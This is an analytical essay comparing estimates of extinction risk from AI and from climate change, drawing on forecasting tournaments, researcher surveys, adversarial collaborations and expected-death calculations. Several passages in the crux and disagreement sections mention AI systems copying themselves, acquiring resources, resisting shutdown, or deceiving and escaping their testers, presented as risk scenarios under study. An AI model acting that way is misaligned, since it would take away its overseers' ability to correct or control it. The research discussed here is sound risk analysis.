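Most of the four reasons are hard to test, but "not yet" was partly a claim about what AI could do in 2023, and some of the evidence for it is now out of date. One objector wrote that AI was "just taking information and rewriting it", and another complained that Siri couldn't reliably transcribe a text message. AI systems now write large programs, prove new theorems and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

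Some researchers' worries have become more immediate too. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The fear is that AI could build better AI, which would then improve AI even faster. AI systems had not done this at the time of the interviews, and academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were. A year later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discussed the same possibility. Its co-authors include Hinton and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

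The difference between 20 out of 25 in the interviews and 3.4% in the London survey shouldn't be read as a change in opinion. Field and colleagues chose prominent people, asked about a particular scenario, and let them name more than one risk. The London sample was also 77% academic, and academics were the more sceptical group in the interviews.

The "not yet" objection also depends on more than AI's present abilities. Rethink Priorities noticed that many objectors went straight from "AI can't do this now" to "we needn't worry now". That conclusion also requires assuming that AI won't become capable soon and that people will have time to respond when it does. Events since 2023 have made the first assumption much harder to hold, and the second remains untested. Some objectors put the danger a century away. Three years of progress can't refute that view, but it should make them less confident.

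If people were less worried about AI because they thought advanced AI was far off, they should be more worried now. One of Trötzmüller's sceptics said that if advanced AI were about 20 years off, the world should put a lot of effort into safety even if success was unlikely. In November 2023 a reader of his post asked how many of the 22 people had changed their minds, but nobody seems to have checked. AI's rise in AXA's survey of public worries fits the prediction, but the people who chose AI mostly mentioned rights, data and jobs, so something else may explain the rise.

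### Climate campaigners and AI protesters

Researchers don't seem to have interviewed climate scientists systematically about extinction from AI, or AI protesters about climate change. The available accounts come from journalism and a few published conversations, mostly with campaigners.

In an interview the AI Now Institute published ahead of a 2026 summit in India, the writer and climate campaigner Naomi Klein objects to AI on climate grounds. She argues that the race to build ever larger systems has given fossil fuel companies a new market just as solar power was becoming cheaper than gas. She says society can either move off fossil fuels in time or cover the world in data centres "to summon a digital god", but not both. She doesn't discuss whether such an AI might be dangerous. None of the four reasons fits her case well, because she sees AI and the corporate power behind it as part of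 the climate problem. Her view doesn't represent all climate campaigners, since one of them, Bill McKibben, signed the 2023 statement.

Some people have moved from climate or environmental work to AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Felix de Simone, an organiser at the protest group PauseAI US who began his career in environmental policy. He learned from climate campaigning that "we shouldn't trust industry", and he fears that AI will become as politically polarised as climate change. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist, switched to AI safety in 2021. He is wary of an alliance with broader anti-AI groups and says the two sides can't agree on the water used by data centres. Guido Reichstadter, who went on hunger strike against AI, had earlier completed a two-week hunger strike over climate change, according to Futurism's *Defiance AI-o*.

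These histories suggest that people can worry about one danger without worrying less about the other. They don't establish which danger these people consider worse. Nguyen's job change suggests where he thought his own work would do the most good, but he may think climate change is the bigger problem for society. Attending a protest is even weaker evidence of which danger someone considers worse. At a London march described in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk while other speakers raised different harms.

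### Whether people know their own reasons

All this evidence relies on people knowing why they hold their views, and Rethink Priorities warns that they may not. For example, a person might dislike the statement because it comes from the technology industry, and only then look for an argument against it, such as "not yet," which is easy to find. She may sincerely believe the argument and not realize that her dislike came first. People can also have more reasons than they need to reject AI risk. If someone has three and mentions only one, refuting that one won't change her mind.

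The problem affects some of the five explanations more than others. People readily cite probabilities and evidence, and some cite values, but hardly anyone writes "because my friends think so" or "because of how I vote". Trötzmüller's sceptics gave social explanations mostly for other people's opinions. They suggested that AI safety had become a cult around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that working on it brought status, and that researchers had talked themselves into believing their own jobs were important. They mostly gave arguments for their own views, though some said they were reassured that so few AI researchers seemed alarmed. Counting stated reasons will therefore understate the influence of community and identity, if they have any.

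Some people may also be giving answers they hadn't thought of before. Thirty of Gates's interviewees said at some point that advanced AI would never happen, but nine of them also gave a date for it in the same conversation. Five or six months later, 51% of the participants reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. This is also self-reported, and Gates's interviews didn't all include the same questions. But if an hour-long interview can have this effect, some participants probably didn't have a settled view beforehand.

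Experiments can test reasons more directly. Rethink Priorities proposes varying the message, and the simplest version would show half the sample the 2023 statement and the other half the same sentence without the mention of pandemics and nuclear war. If the comparison caused much of the "other priorities" objection, more people should agree with the shorter sentence. Rethink Priorities also proposes correcting a misconception, such as the belief that an AI can do only what its programmers told it to do. Researchers would correct it for a random half of the sample and then ask everyone about AI risk. If people accept the correction but keep their overall view, that view didn't depend on the reason they gave.

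Interviewers can also ask people in advance what would change their minds (their "crux") and then see whether it does. Forecasters have tried a version of this in structured debates. To test the answer "not yet", researchers would need to interview the same people every year or two as AI improves. They could start with those who said in 2023 that AI might be a danger "in a few years".

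## How far apart are the estimates of extinction risk, and is the gap large enough?

Estimates of the chance that AI will end humanity by the early 2100s run from 1 in 200,000 to about 1 in 4. Few people have published a figure for climate change, and the two best known are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. These ranges are wide enough that two people who accept different estimates could easily disagree about which problem should come first. Their answers also depend partly on how they weigh harms other than extinction, since climate change is already killing people and could be terrible without ending humanity.

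### Estimates for AI

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the most widely quoted figures in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 1,000 for climate change, with 1 in 6 for all causes together. These figures cover more than extinction, and they are one person's judgement on subjects ranging from asteroids to viruses.

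In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts and then spent months trying to change each other's minds. About half were experts on particular risks, and the rest were superforecasters, generalists selected for their accuracy on short-range questions. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that his team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. For the tournament, "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

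The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. The estimates were proportionally closer for a catastrophe, at 12% and 2.13%, and much further apart for extinction by 2050, at 1.1% and 0.03%. The two groups also disagreed about other dangers, but they disagreed most about AI. The institute's own summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, puts the median chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

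The 3% estimate comes from only 29 people, who weren't a random sample of AI researchers. Around 42% of the tournament's experts, across all subjects, had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out before the tournament ended.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. The people who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. The median for extinction from AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of five people. This might mean that good judges of risk are less worried, but Hadshar points out that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting each other, and that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

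The AI Impacts survey, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reached far more researchers. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues answered it. The familiar 5% median comes from 1,321 of them. They were asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", as Kestin and Soares quote the question, with no deadline. The mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures.

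Critics of the survey doubt that such answers measure a stable belief, and some of its results support that doubt. Grace and colleagues gave differently worded questions to different random groups. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The median answer to a question about humans failing to control advanced AI was 10%, twice the median for the general question, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome.

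Wording had a bigger effect on questions about dates. Respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be automatable by 2116, though these sound like nearly the same event. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers are about 70 years apart, and they warn that AI researchers aren't experts in forecasting. Still, a factor of two between wordings is small compared with the differences between people. Hadshar's list of earlier estimates includes one of 0.0005% for extinction from AI by 2120, one ten-thousandth of the survey's median.

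The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers May and June 2026 and draws on a panel the institute has surveyed regularly since 2025. The panel's experts estimated the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Their median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. "Slow" means AI remains a capable assistant, and "rapid" means it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work.

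In the rapid case, the experts gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause, and the median expert attributed two-thirds of the risk to AI. In the slow case, the share attributed to AI was about 30%. So an expert who expects slow progress can think most of the risk comes from other causes, yet agree with those who expect rapid progress about what very powerful AI would do.

| Source | Event | Whose judgement | Estimate for AI |
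|---|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020) | Existential catastrophe within about a century | One philosopher | 10% |
| Hadshar, on the 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 29 AI experts (median) | 3% |
| Hadshar, on the 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 88 superforecasters (median) | 0.38% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 1,321 AI researchers (median) | 5% |
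| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel | More than a tenth of humanity killed within five years, by 2100 | AI experts (median) | 2% (slow progress) to 10% (rapid) |

The last row isn't an estimate of extinction risk, so the table doesn't show that experts raised their estimate from 3% to 10%. The closest comparison for that row is the 12% chance of catastrophe that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022.

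Groups selected for their opinions are further apart than any of these. For a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who were either worried about AI or sceptical of the risk. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the worried group's estimate started at 25% and the sceptics' at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference.

### How far to trust small percentages

Karger also warned that researchers don't know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. Most of what they know about forecasting comes from questions where the right answer is between about 20% and 80%.

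The tournament's organisers also surveyed members of the public, who gave far lower chances of extinction when asked for odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when asked for a percentage. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement put the difference at a factor of a million. Perhaps people who think extinction is possible but very unlikely write "1%" on one form and "1 in 10 million" on the other, and mean the same thing by both. One of the institute's employees replied that the effect was probably smaller for experts, who already had views on the subject, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but he didn't say how much smaller. If asking for odds divided the superforecasters' figure by even a thousand, 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000.

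Accuracy on short-range questions hasn't settled whose estimates to believe either. By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. Superforecasters did worse on AI, however. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

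The tournament provides some support for the view that superforecasters should now raise their estimates of extinction risk. In a survey afterwards, superforecasters who gave a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100 raised it to 1% on the assumption that AGI would arrive by 2070. Many forecasters now expect it earlier. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster on its 2026 panel gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median superforecaster's midpoint estimate for the date is 2047. An extinction estimate of 1% would be a third of the experts' 3%, but it is only a rough guide to what the tournament's superforecasters might say today, because the two surveys define AGI differently and the panels aren't the same people.

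### Estimates for climate change

The tournament produced no matching figure for climate change. The organisers explain in their full report that they left the question out on expert advice, partly because climate experts told them in pilot interviews that they would give extinction an extremely low probability. The other reason was that the effects would be too slow to count as a catastrophe under the tournament's definition, and much of the harm might be indirect.

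The first reason is some evidence that climate experts consider extinction very unlikely, though it comes from a summary of a few interviews, not a survey. The second follows from the five-year limit. If climate change killed 2 billion people evenly over fifty years, about 200 million would die in any five-year period, or roughly 2.4% of the present population. That would be the worst disaster in human history, but it wouldn't meet the tournament's threshold of 10%.

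The tournament's other figures can't be used to work out an extinction risk for climate change. Superforecasters put extinction from any cause at 1%, while their estimates for AI, nuclear war, disease and natural disasters add up to about 0.47%. Climate change could be part of the rest, but so could any other unnamed cause, and separate medians needn't add up to the median for the total. If climate change led to a nuclear war that ended humanity, a forecaster would presumably have counted it under nuclear war.

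John Halstead's book-length report *Climate Change and Longtermism* (2022) makes the most detailed case that the risk of extinction from climate change is tiny. Halstead, who did climate research for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), examines how much carbon people will emit, how much warming it will cause, and how much harm the warming will do. He argues that cheaper clean energy and better policy have made the worst emissions scenario in the scientific literature unlikely. He also struggled to find a way for climate change to cause extinction by itself, because much of the planet would remain habitable even after extreme warming. He therefore considers the indirect risk, mostly from war between great powers, more important. His best guess for the indirect risk is around 1 in 100,000, and he found it hard to construct an estimate above 1 in 1,000.

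80,000 Hours reached a similar conclusion, judging climate change hundreds of times less likely than a catastrophic pandemic to cause extinction directly. Including indirect risk narrows the difference, but climate change still seemed more than ten times less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. Ord, by contrast, had put the risk from each at 1 in 1,000. So people who share similar values and have read much of the same work can still disagree about the risk from climate change by a factor of ten or a hundred.

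Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and ten colleagues made the opposing case in "Climate Endgame" (2022). They argued that scientists have hardly studied the worst outcomes, so no one should be very confident that those outcomes are negligible. They didn't estimate a probability. Borenstein (2022), in *Chances of climate catastrophe are ignored, scientists say*, wrote that the group called for a special IPCC report on catastrophic climate change that would cover possibilities such as the collapse of society and human extinction, "however unlikely".

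Kemp and colleagues describe several ways moderate harms could add up to a catastrophe. Climate change might provoke a war or help a disease spread. It might also strain many systems at once, so that failed harvests, debts, lost land and migration make each other worse until whole states fail. A world weakened by climate change might not recover from a separate disaster, such as a nuclear war. A study that adds separate estimates of deaths from heat and hunger would miss most of this. Kemp and colleagues also point out that climate change contributed to the fall of some past societies and to all five great mass extinctions.

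Past collapses and mass extinctions are weaker evidence that climate change could cause human extinction than they seem. The societies that fell were regional and had no fertiliser, global trade or weather forecasts, and the species that died out in mass extinctions couldn't build shelters or store food. But modern societies depend more on each other, so a failure in one could spread to others, though the others could also help relieve it.

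In the first published reply, the environmental researchers Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie argued that climate science already pays too much attention to extreme scenarios, because so many studies use an emissions path that the world is no longer on. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic climate risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study. Both sides may be right about the literature, since hundreds of papers have modelled very high emissions but very few have examined whether the resulting warming would bring down a government or start a war.

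Current projections support Halstead's view on emissions. The United Nations Environment Programme's 2025 assessment put warming this century at about 2.8°C under current policies, close to the median of 2.7°C among IPCC authors. But 2.8°C is a central estimate, and warming could be higher if the climate is more sensitive to carbon than scientists think. Clean technology has also sometimes fallen short of expectations. In its 2025 follow-up to the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that machines had captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

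The argument became more heated over MacAskill's book, in which he wrote that even 15°C of warming would not push most farming regions past the temperatures that kill crops. Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of longtermism, asked several researchers about MacAskill's claims and published their scathing replies in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in late 2022. Kemp, one of the researchers, thought it simplistic to infer that civilisation would survive if farming survived in some places.

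MacAskill's claim about crops is narrower than it might seem. Showing that a civilisation could collapse doesn't refute it, and the claim is little evidence that a civilisation could withstand 15°C of warming. Torres's consultation is useful for learning what the objections are, but not how common they are among climate scientists, because Torres, a critic, chose whom to ask and whom to quote.

Part of this dispute is about which outcome matters. Halstead estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe, while much of "Climate Endgame" concerns mass death and collapse, from which humanity might recover. Someone could accept Halstead's 1 in 100,000 and still agree with Kemp that a collapse killing a billion people is likely enough to deserve far more study.

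### Expected deaths among people alive today

People often assume that putting AI risk first requires caring a great deal about future generations. A rough calculation can test this by counting only the people alive today, about 8.2 billion. Multiplying that number by the probability of extinction gives the expected deaths.

For climate change, the table uses the projection that 80,000 Hours cites, from the economist R. Daniel Bressler's *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021).

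| Danger and assumption | Expected deaths by 2100 |
|---|---|
| AI, 3% chance of extinction (AI experts) | 246 million |
| Climate change, 4.1°C of warming | 83 million |
| AI, 0.38% chance of extinction (superforecasters) | 31 million |
| Climate change, 2.4°C of warming | 9 million |
| AI, 0.088% chance of extinction (best-scoring superforecasters) | 7 million |

With the experts' 3%, AI comes first whether warming stops at 2.4°C or reaches 4.1°C, even without counting future generations. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, AI comes first at 2.4°C, but climate change does at 4.1°C. With the lowest figure, climate change comes first at both levels, though only narrowly at 2.4°C.

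AI outranks climate change if its probability of causing extinction is above about 0.11% in a world that warms by 2.4°C, or about 1% in a world that warms by 4.1°C. Most of the published estimates for AI are above the first threshold, and several are above the second.

Someone unsure how much the climate will warm can combine the two projections. With a 20% chance of 4.1°C and an 80% chance of 2.4°C, expected climate deaths are about 24 million, a little below the superforecasters' 31 million for AI. The chance of 4.1°C would have to be about 30% for the expected deaths to be equal. That mixture averages 2.9°C, slightly more than current policies are likely to produce, so on the superforecasters' figures the two dangers have similar expected death tolls.

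### What the calculation leaves out

The example omits AI disasters that would kill many people but not everyone. Superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance to AI killing more than a tenth of humanity, which includes the 0.38% for extinction. The remaining 1.75% covers disasters that would each kill at least 820 million people, so including them adds at least 14 million expected deaths and brings the total to about 45 million. The same calculation raises the experts' total to about 320 million. Subtracting one median from another is a crude method, but it is better than leaving these disasters out.

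The same calculation can be applied to the 2026 panel's figures. A 2% chance of at least 820 million deaths gives 16 million expected deaths, and a 10% chance gives 82 million, almost exactly the toll projected for 4.1°C of warming. Which danger comes first could therefore depend on how fast an expert thinks AI will progress before 2030.

The climate estimates are incomplete too. Bressler's projection mainly counts deaths from heat, and he has said it could be a vast underestimate because it leaves out floods, storms, crop failures and other effects. In *Could climate change make Earth uninhabitable for humans?*, Niel Bowerman estimates that climate change has already caused roughly hundreds of thousands of premature deaths, and he thinks the toll could grow to hundreds of millions. A toll of 250 million would match the AI experts' figure, though it might take much longer to reach.

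The projection also includes no war or collapse of the sort that worries Kemp. Suppose, for illustration, that climate change raises the chance of a nuclear catastrophe this century from the superforecasters' 4% to 5%. That extra percentage point adds at least 8 million expected deaths, nearly doubling the projected toll at 2.4°C of warming. The risk of extinction from climate change adds only 82,000 expected deaths if Halstead's estimate of 1 in 100,000 is right, but Ord's 1 in 1,000 would add about 8 million if everyone died, almost as many as the projection gives for 2.4°C. On Halstead's figure, nearly all the expected deaths from climate change come from outcomes that most of humanity would survive.

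Strictly counting deaths among people alive today would lower the totals for both AI and climate change, but nobody can say by how much without knowing when the deaths would happen. Superforecasters put more than nine-tenths of this century's extinction risk from AI after 2050. A 30-year-old today would be over 100 by the end of the century, so many of the 8.2 billion people in the calculation will have died of something else before the risk is greatest. Many of the people in Bressler's projection haven't been born yet.

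The example also counts only deaths, so it leaves out injury, lost homes, extinct species and a permanent loss of human control without mass death. It treats a small chance of losing everyone as equal to the certain loss of a few tens of millions of people, an equivalence many would reject. Because it measures only how bad each danger is, it can't show where an extra $100 would do the most good.

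### From probabilities to rankings

The gap in probabilities is large enough to produce opposite rankings. In the institute's later project, the worried group's estimate of 25% corresponds to about 2 billion expected deaths, and the sceptics' 0.1% to 8 million. Climate change, at 9 to 83 million, lies between them. Two people from those groups could agree about the climate and the value of every life and still rank the dangers differently.

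If only extinction counts, the gap between the tournament's experts and superforecasters doesn't change which risk comes first. Even the superforecasters' median estimate for AI, 0.38%, is nearly four times Ord's figure for climate change and 380 times Halstead's. Someone who puts climate change first on extinction risk alone must give AI much lower odds than the median superforecaster did, or climate change much higher odds than Ord did. Anyone else who puts climate change first is probably counting harms short of extinction or has a reason unrelated to the odds.

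A high estimate for AI isn't enough to put it first either, because the ranking depends on how the two estimates compare, and doubling both doesn't change it. In the tournament, people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for disease and nuclear weapons. If this extends to climate change, some of the people most frightened of AI are also among the most frightened of climate change.

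The tournament's questions about money and staff provide the most direct evidence on whether probabilities influence rankings. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 extra researchers, among ways of avoiding existential risk. On both questions, experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the odds of extinction differed by a factor of eight. A gap of that size made no difference to which risk they put first, at least when dividing additional resources.

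The organisers also asked participants how they would divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on these risks. On this question the groups did differ after the tournament. Experts still gave the largest share to AI, but superforecasters gave the largest share to nuclear war and the second largest to AI. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, though they thought extinction from AI was five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. Their division of the money fits their estimates of catastrophe better than their estimates of extinction.

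This is what we would expect if probabilities affect priorities and neglectedness can hide the effect. It isn't proof, because superforecasters had put AI first on the same question before the tournament, and the change involved nuclear war, not climate change. The connection between probabilities and priorities can also be weak. Most American voters who told Jain's pollsters that AI was likely to cause extinction left it out of their top two issues. A superforecaster who gives AI a 0.38% chance of ending humanity and still wants the next $10,000 spent on AI risk wouldn't switch to climate change on hearing that the odds are low.

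## Why do the estimates stay apart after people share their reasons?

In the most thorough test so far, people who disagreed about a probability hardly changed their estimates after reading the same material and hearing each other's arguments. If they had disagreed only because they knew different things, their estimates should have moved closer together.

### Eight weeks of argument

In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it to work out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, read essays making the case for concern, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had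 a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

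The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously that spring. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs. By the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics (2%) was still below the lowest in the concerned group (2.4%).

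Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining disagreement. In a closing survey, each group listed the other side's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. Some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and a person can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why others find it convincing. But 80 hours is far more than most people spend on AI risk before forming an opinion.

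Other adversarial collaborations have had similar results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports on 29 scholars who took part in 13 of them. Most of these collaborations ended with a deeper understanding of the problem and no clear winner. All 29 scholars had finished their projects, so the study doesn't cover collaborations that broke down before the end.

### The best shared crux

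The organisers and participants came up with about 250 questions as possible cruxes. For the most promising, participants estimated the chance of a "yes", almost always by 2030, and what their estimate of the risk would be after a "yes". The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

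Learning the answer should close only about 5% of the gap, on average. Take two participants, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the answer is yes, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If the answer is no, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19 points. Both thought "no" was more likely, so on average the gap would shrink by about one point, mostly because Yael would lower the estimate if the answer is no.

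The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake to a "yes", raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The concerned group's median would stay at about 25%, so the gap in percentage points would hardly change, but the ratio between the groups would fall from 250 to 25. On the rough count of expected deaths, AI overtakes climate change at an estimate of about 0.11% if the world warms by 2.4°C, and about 1% if it warms by 4.1°C. A convincing demonstration could therefore lead many sceptics to put AI first while they still considered the concerned group's estimates absurd. The median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance.

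Sceptics can't consistently expect the answer to any one disputed question to change their minds much, however open-minded they are. Suppose a woman puts the risk at 0.1% but thinks there is a 20% chance that events by 2030 will convince her it is 1%. That possibility alone contributes 0.2% (20% of 1%) to her estimate, so her estimate should already be at least 0.2%.

Forecasts about hypothetical events are also unstable. One question described two AI disasters, the second worse than the first. The concerned group's median estimate of existential risk in that case was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour.

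For both groups, the most informative question due to be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their estimates at all. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that when someone participants trust changes their mind, participants would take it as a sign of new evidence, though the study can't rule out that they would simply defer to that person.

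### Disagreement about timing

Despite their different headline estimates, both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected some important tasks to still need people, and robots to lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely used, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

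At one participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider set of outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned group (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

The columns don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. Some of the agreement in the last row comes from the breadth of the question, since a crowded but miserable world counts as a bad outcome and a thousand years allows more time for a bad outcome to happen. Still, these sceptics didn't think AI was harmless. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

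The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32%. At today's population, the sceptics' 1% amounts to at least 49 million expected deaths, which is between the projected climate death tolls for 2.4°C and 4.1°C of warming. So someone this study classes as a sceptic could put either danger first.

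Because the definition of existential catastrophe is strict, the estimates also miss some of people's concern. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI, but otherwise gave probabilities similar to the concerned group's.

### Slow change and long arguments

The two groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. Sceptics tended to start from the historical record, in which the world usually changes slowly and theories about the future usually turn out wrong. The concerned group more often started from the extinction of many large animals on most continents after humans arrived. Sceptics also see the world as more resilient to catastrophe, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary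 evidence, but sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group applied it to the claim that people would survive alongside something much cleverer than themselves.

One participant noticed that sceptics list what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned list what would have to go right for it to survive. This difference can greatly change the estimate, as some invented numbers show. If extinction requires five separate things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance, the probability of all five is about 0.1%. If survival requires five separate things to go right, each with a 95% chance, the probability that at least one fails is about 23%. These results are close to the two groups' medians, though none of the individual chances sounds extreme.

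Both calculations are unreliable because they treat linked steps as independent. An AI that can deceive its testers is probably also better at escaping them, so multiplying the probabilities of the sceptics' steps gives too low an estimate of the risk. One good safety technique might secure several of the conditions for survival at once, so the concerned group's method can give too high an estimate.

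The groups disagreed most clearly about arguments that go beyond what has been observed. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. The concerned group thought this would probably make advanced AI dangerous. The sceptics accepted that it might, but wanted to see it happen before treating it as likely.

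Theoretical reassurance affected the sceptics no more than theoretical warnings did. When participants were asked to suppose that most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution that should work in principle, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' median stayed at 0.1%.

Demonstrations would persuade many sceptics, but only about the early steps. Researchers can show that an AI resists being shut down, but they can't demonstrate human extinction, so both sides eventually have to extrapolate. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know why people choose such different starting points, but they suggest training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons.

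### Tools, agents and newcomers

A larger survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a related split. Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements. Those who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that we can always turn them off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". In the opposing view, AI is an "uncontrollable agent" that will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

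These are clusters of opinions, and many people hold some of each. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Field found that 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those who knew more about it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

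Field's own experiment gives little support to the idea that reading would change sceptics' minds. Participants read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article for comparison. No text changed opinions much. A short passage is a weak test, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had read far more, and their opinions hardly changed either.

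About 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and only about ten respondents (9%) were AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme in which Field carried out the survey. They also held unusually strong views. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI was 1.29, compared with 2.93 among academics. A few people with such extreme answers can strengthen the correlations across a small sample, so the clusters may partly reflect the difference between those ten and everyone else.

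The Harvard audience did change its estimates after about an hour. Kestin and Soares found that the change depended heavily on how much people had already heard about AI risk. Of the 15 who had heard a little, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

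The median's rise from 50% to 70% also makes the overall change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven broad bands, and 61% chose the same one both times. The average rose from about 51% to 57%.

Arguments for AI risk may therefore have most of their effect when people first hear them. That would explain why an hour moved newcomers while eight weeks barely moved people with settled views. The Harvard newcomers, though, heard the case from Soares, a committed advocate who co-wrote the study. The interviewer raised counterarguments, but no sceptic gave a talk. A persuasive sceptic might have moved the same people just as far in the other direction.

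### Specific paths and connected systems

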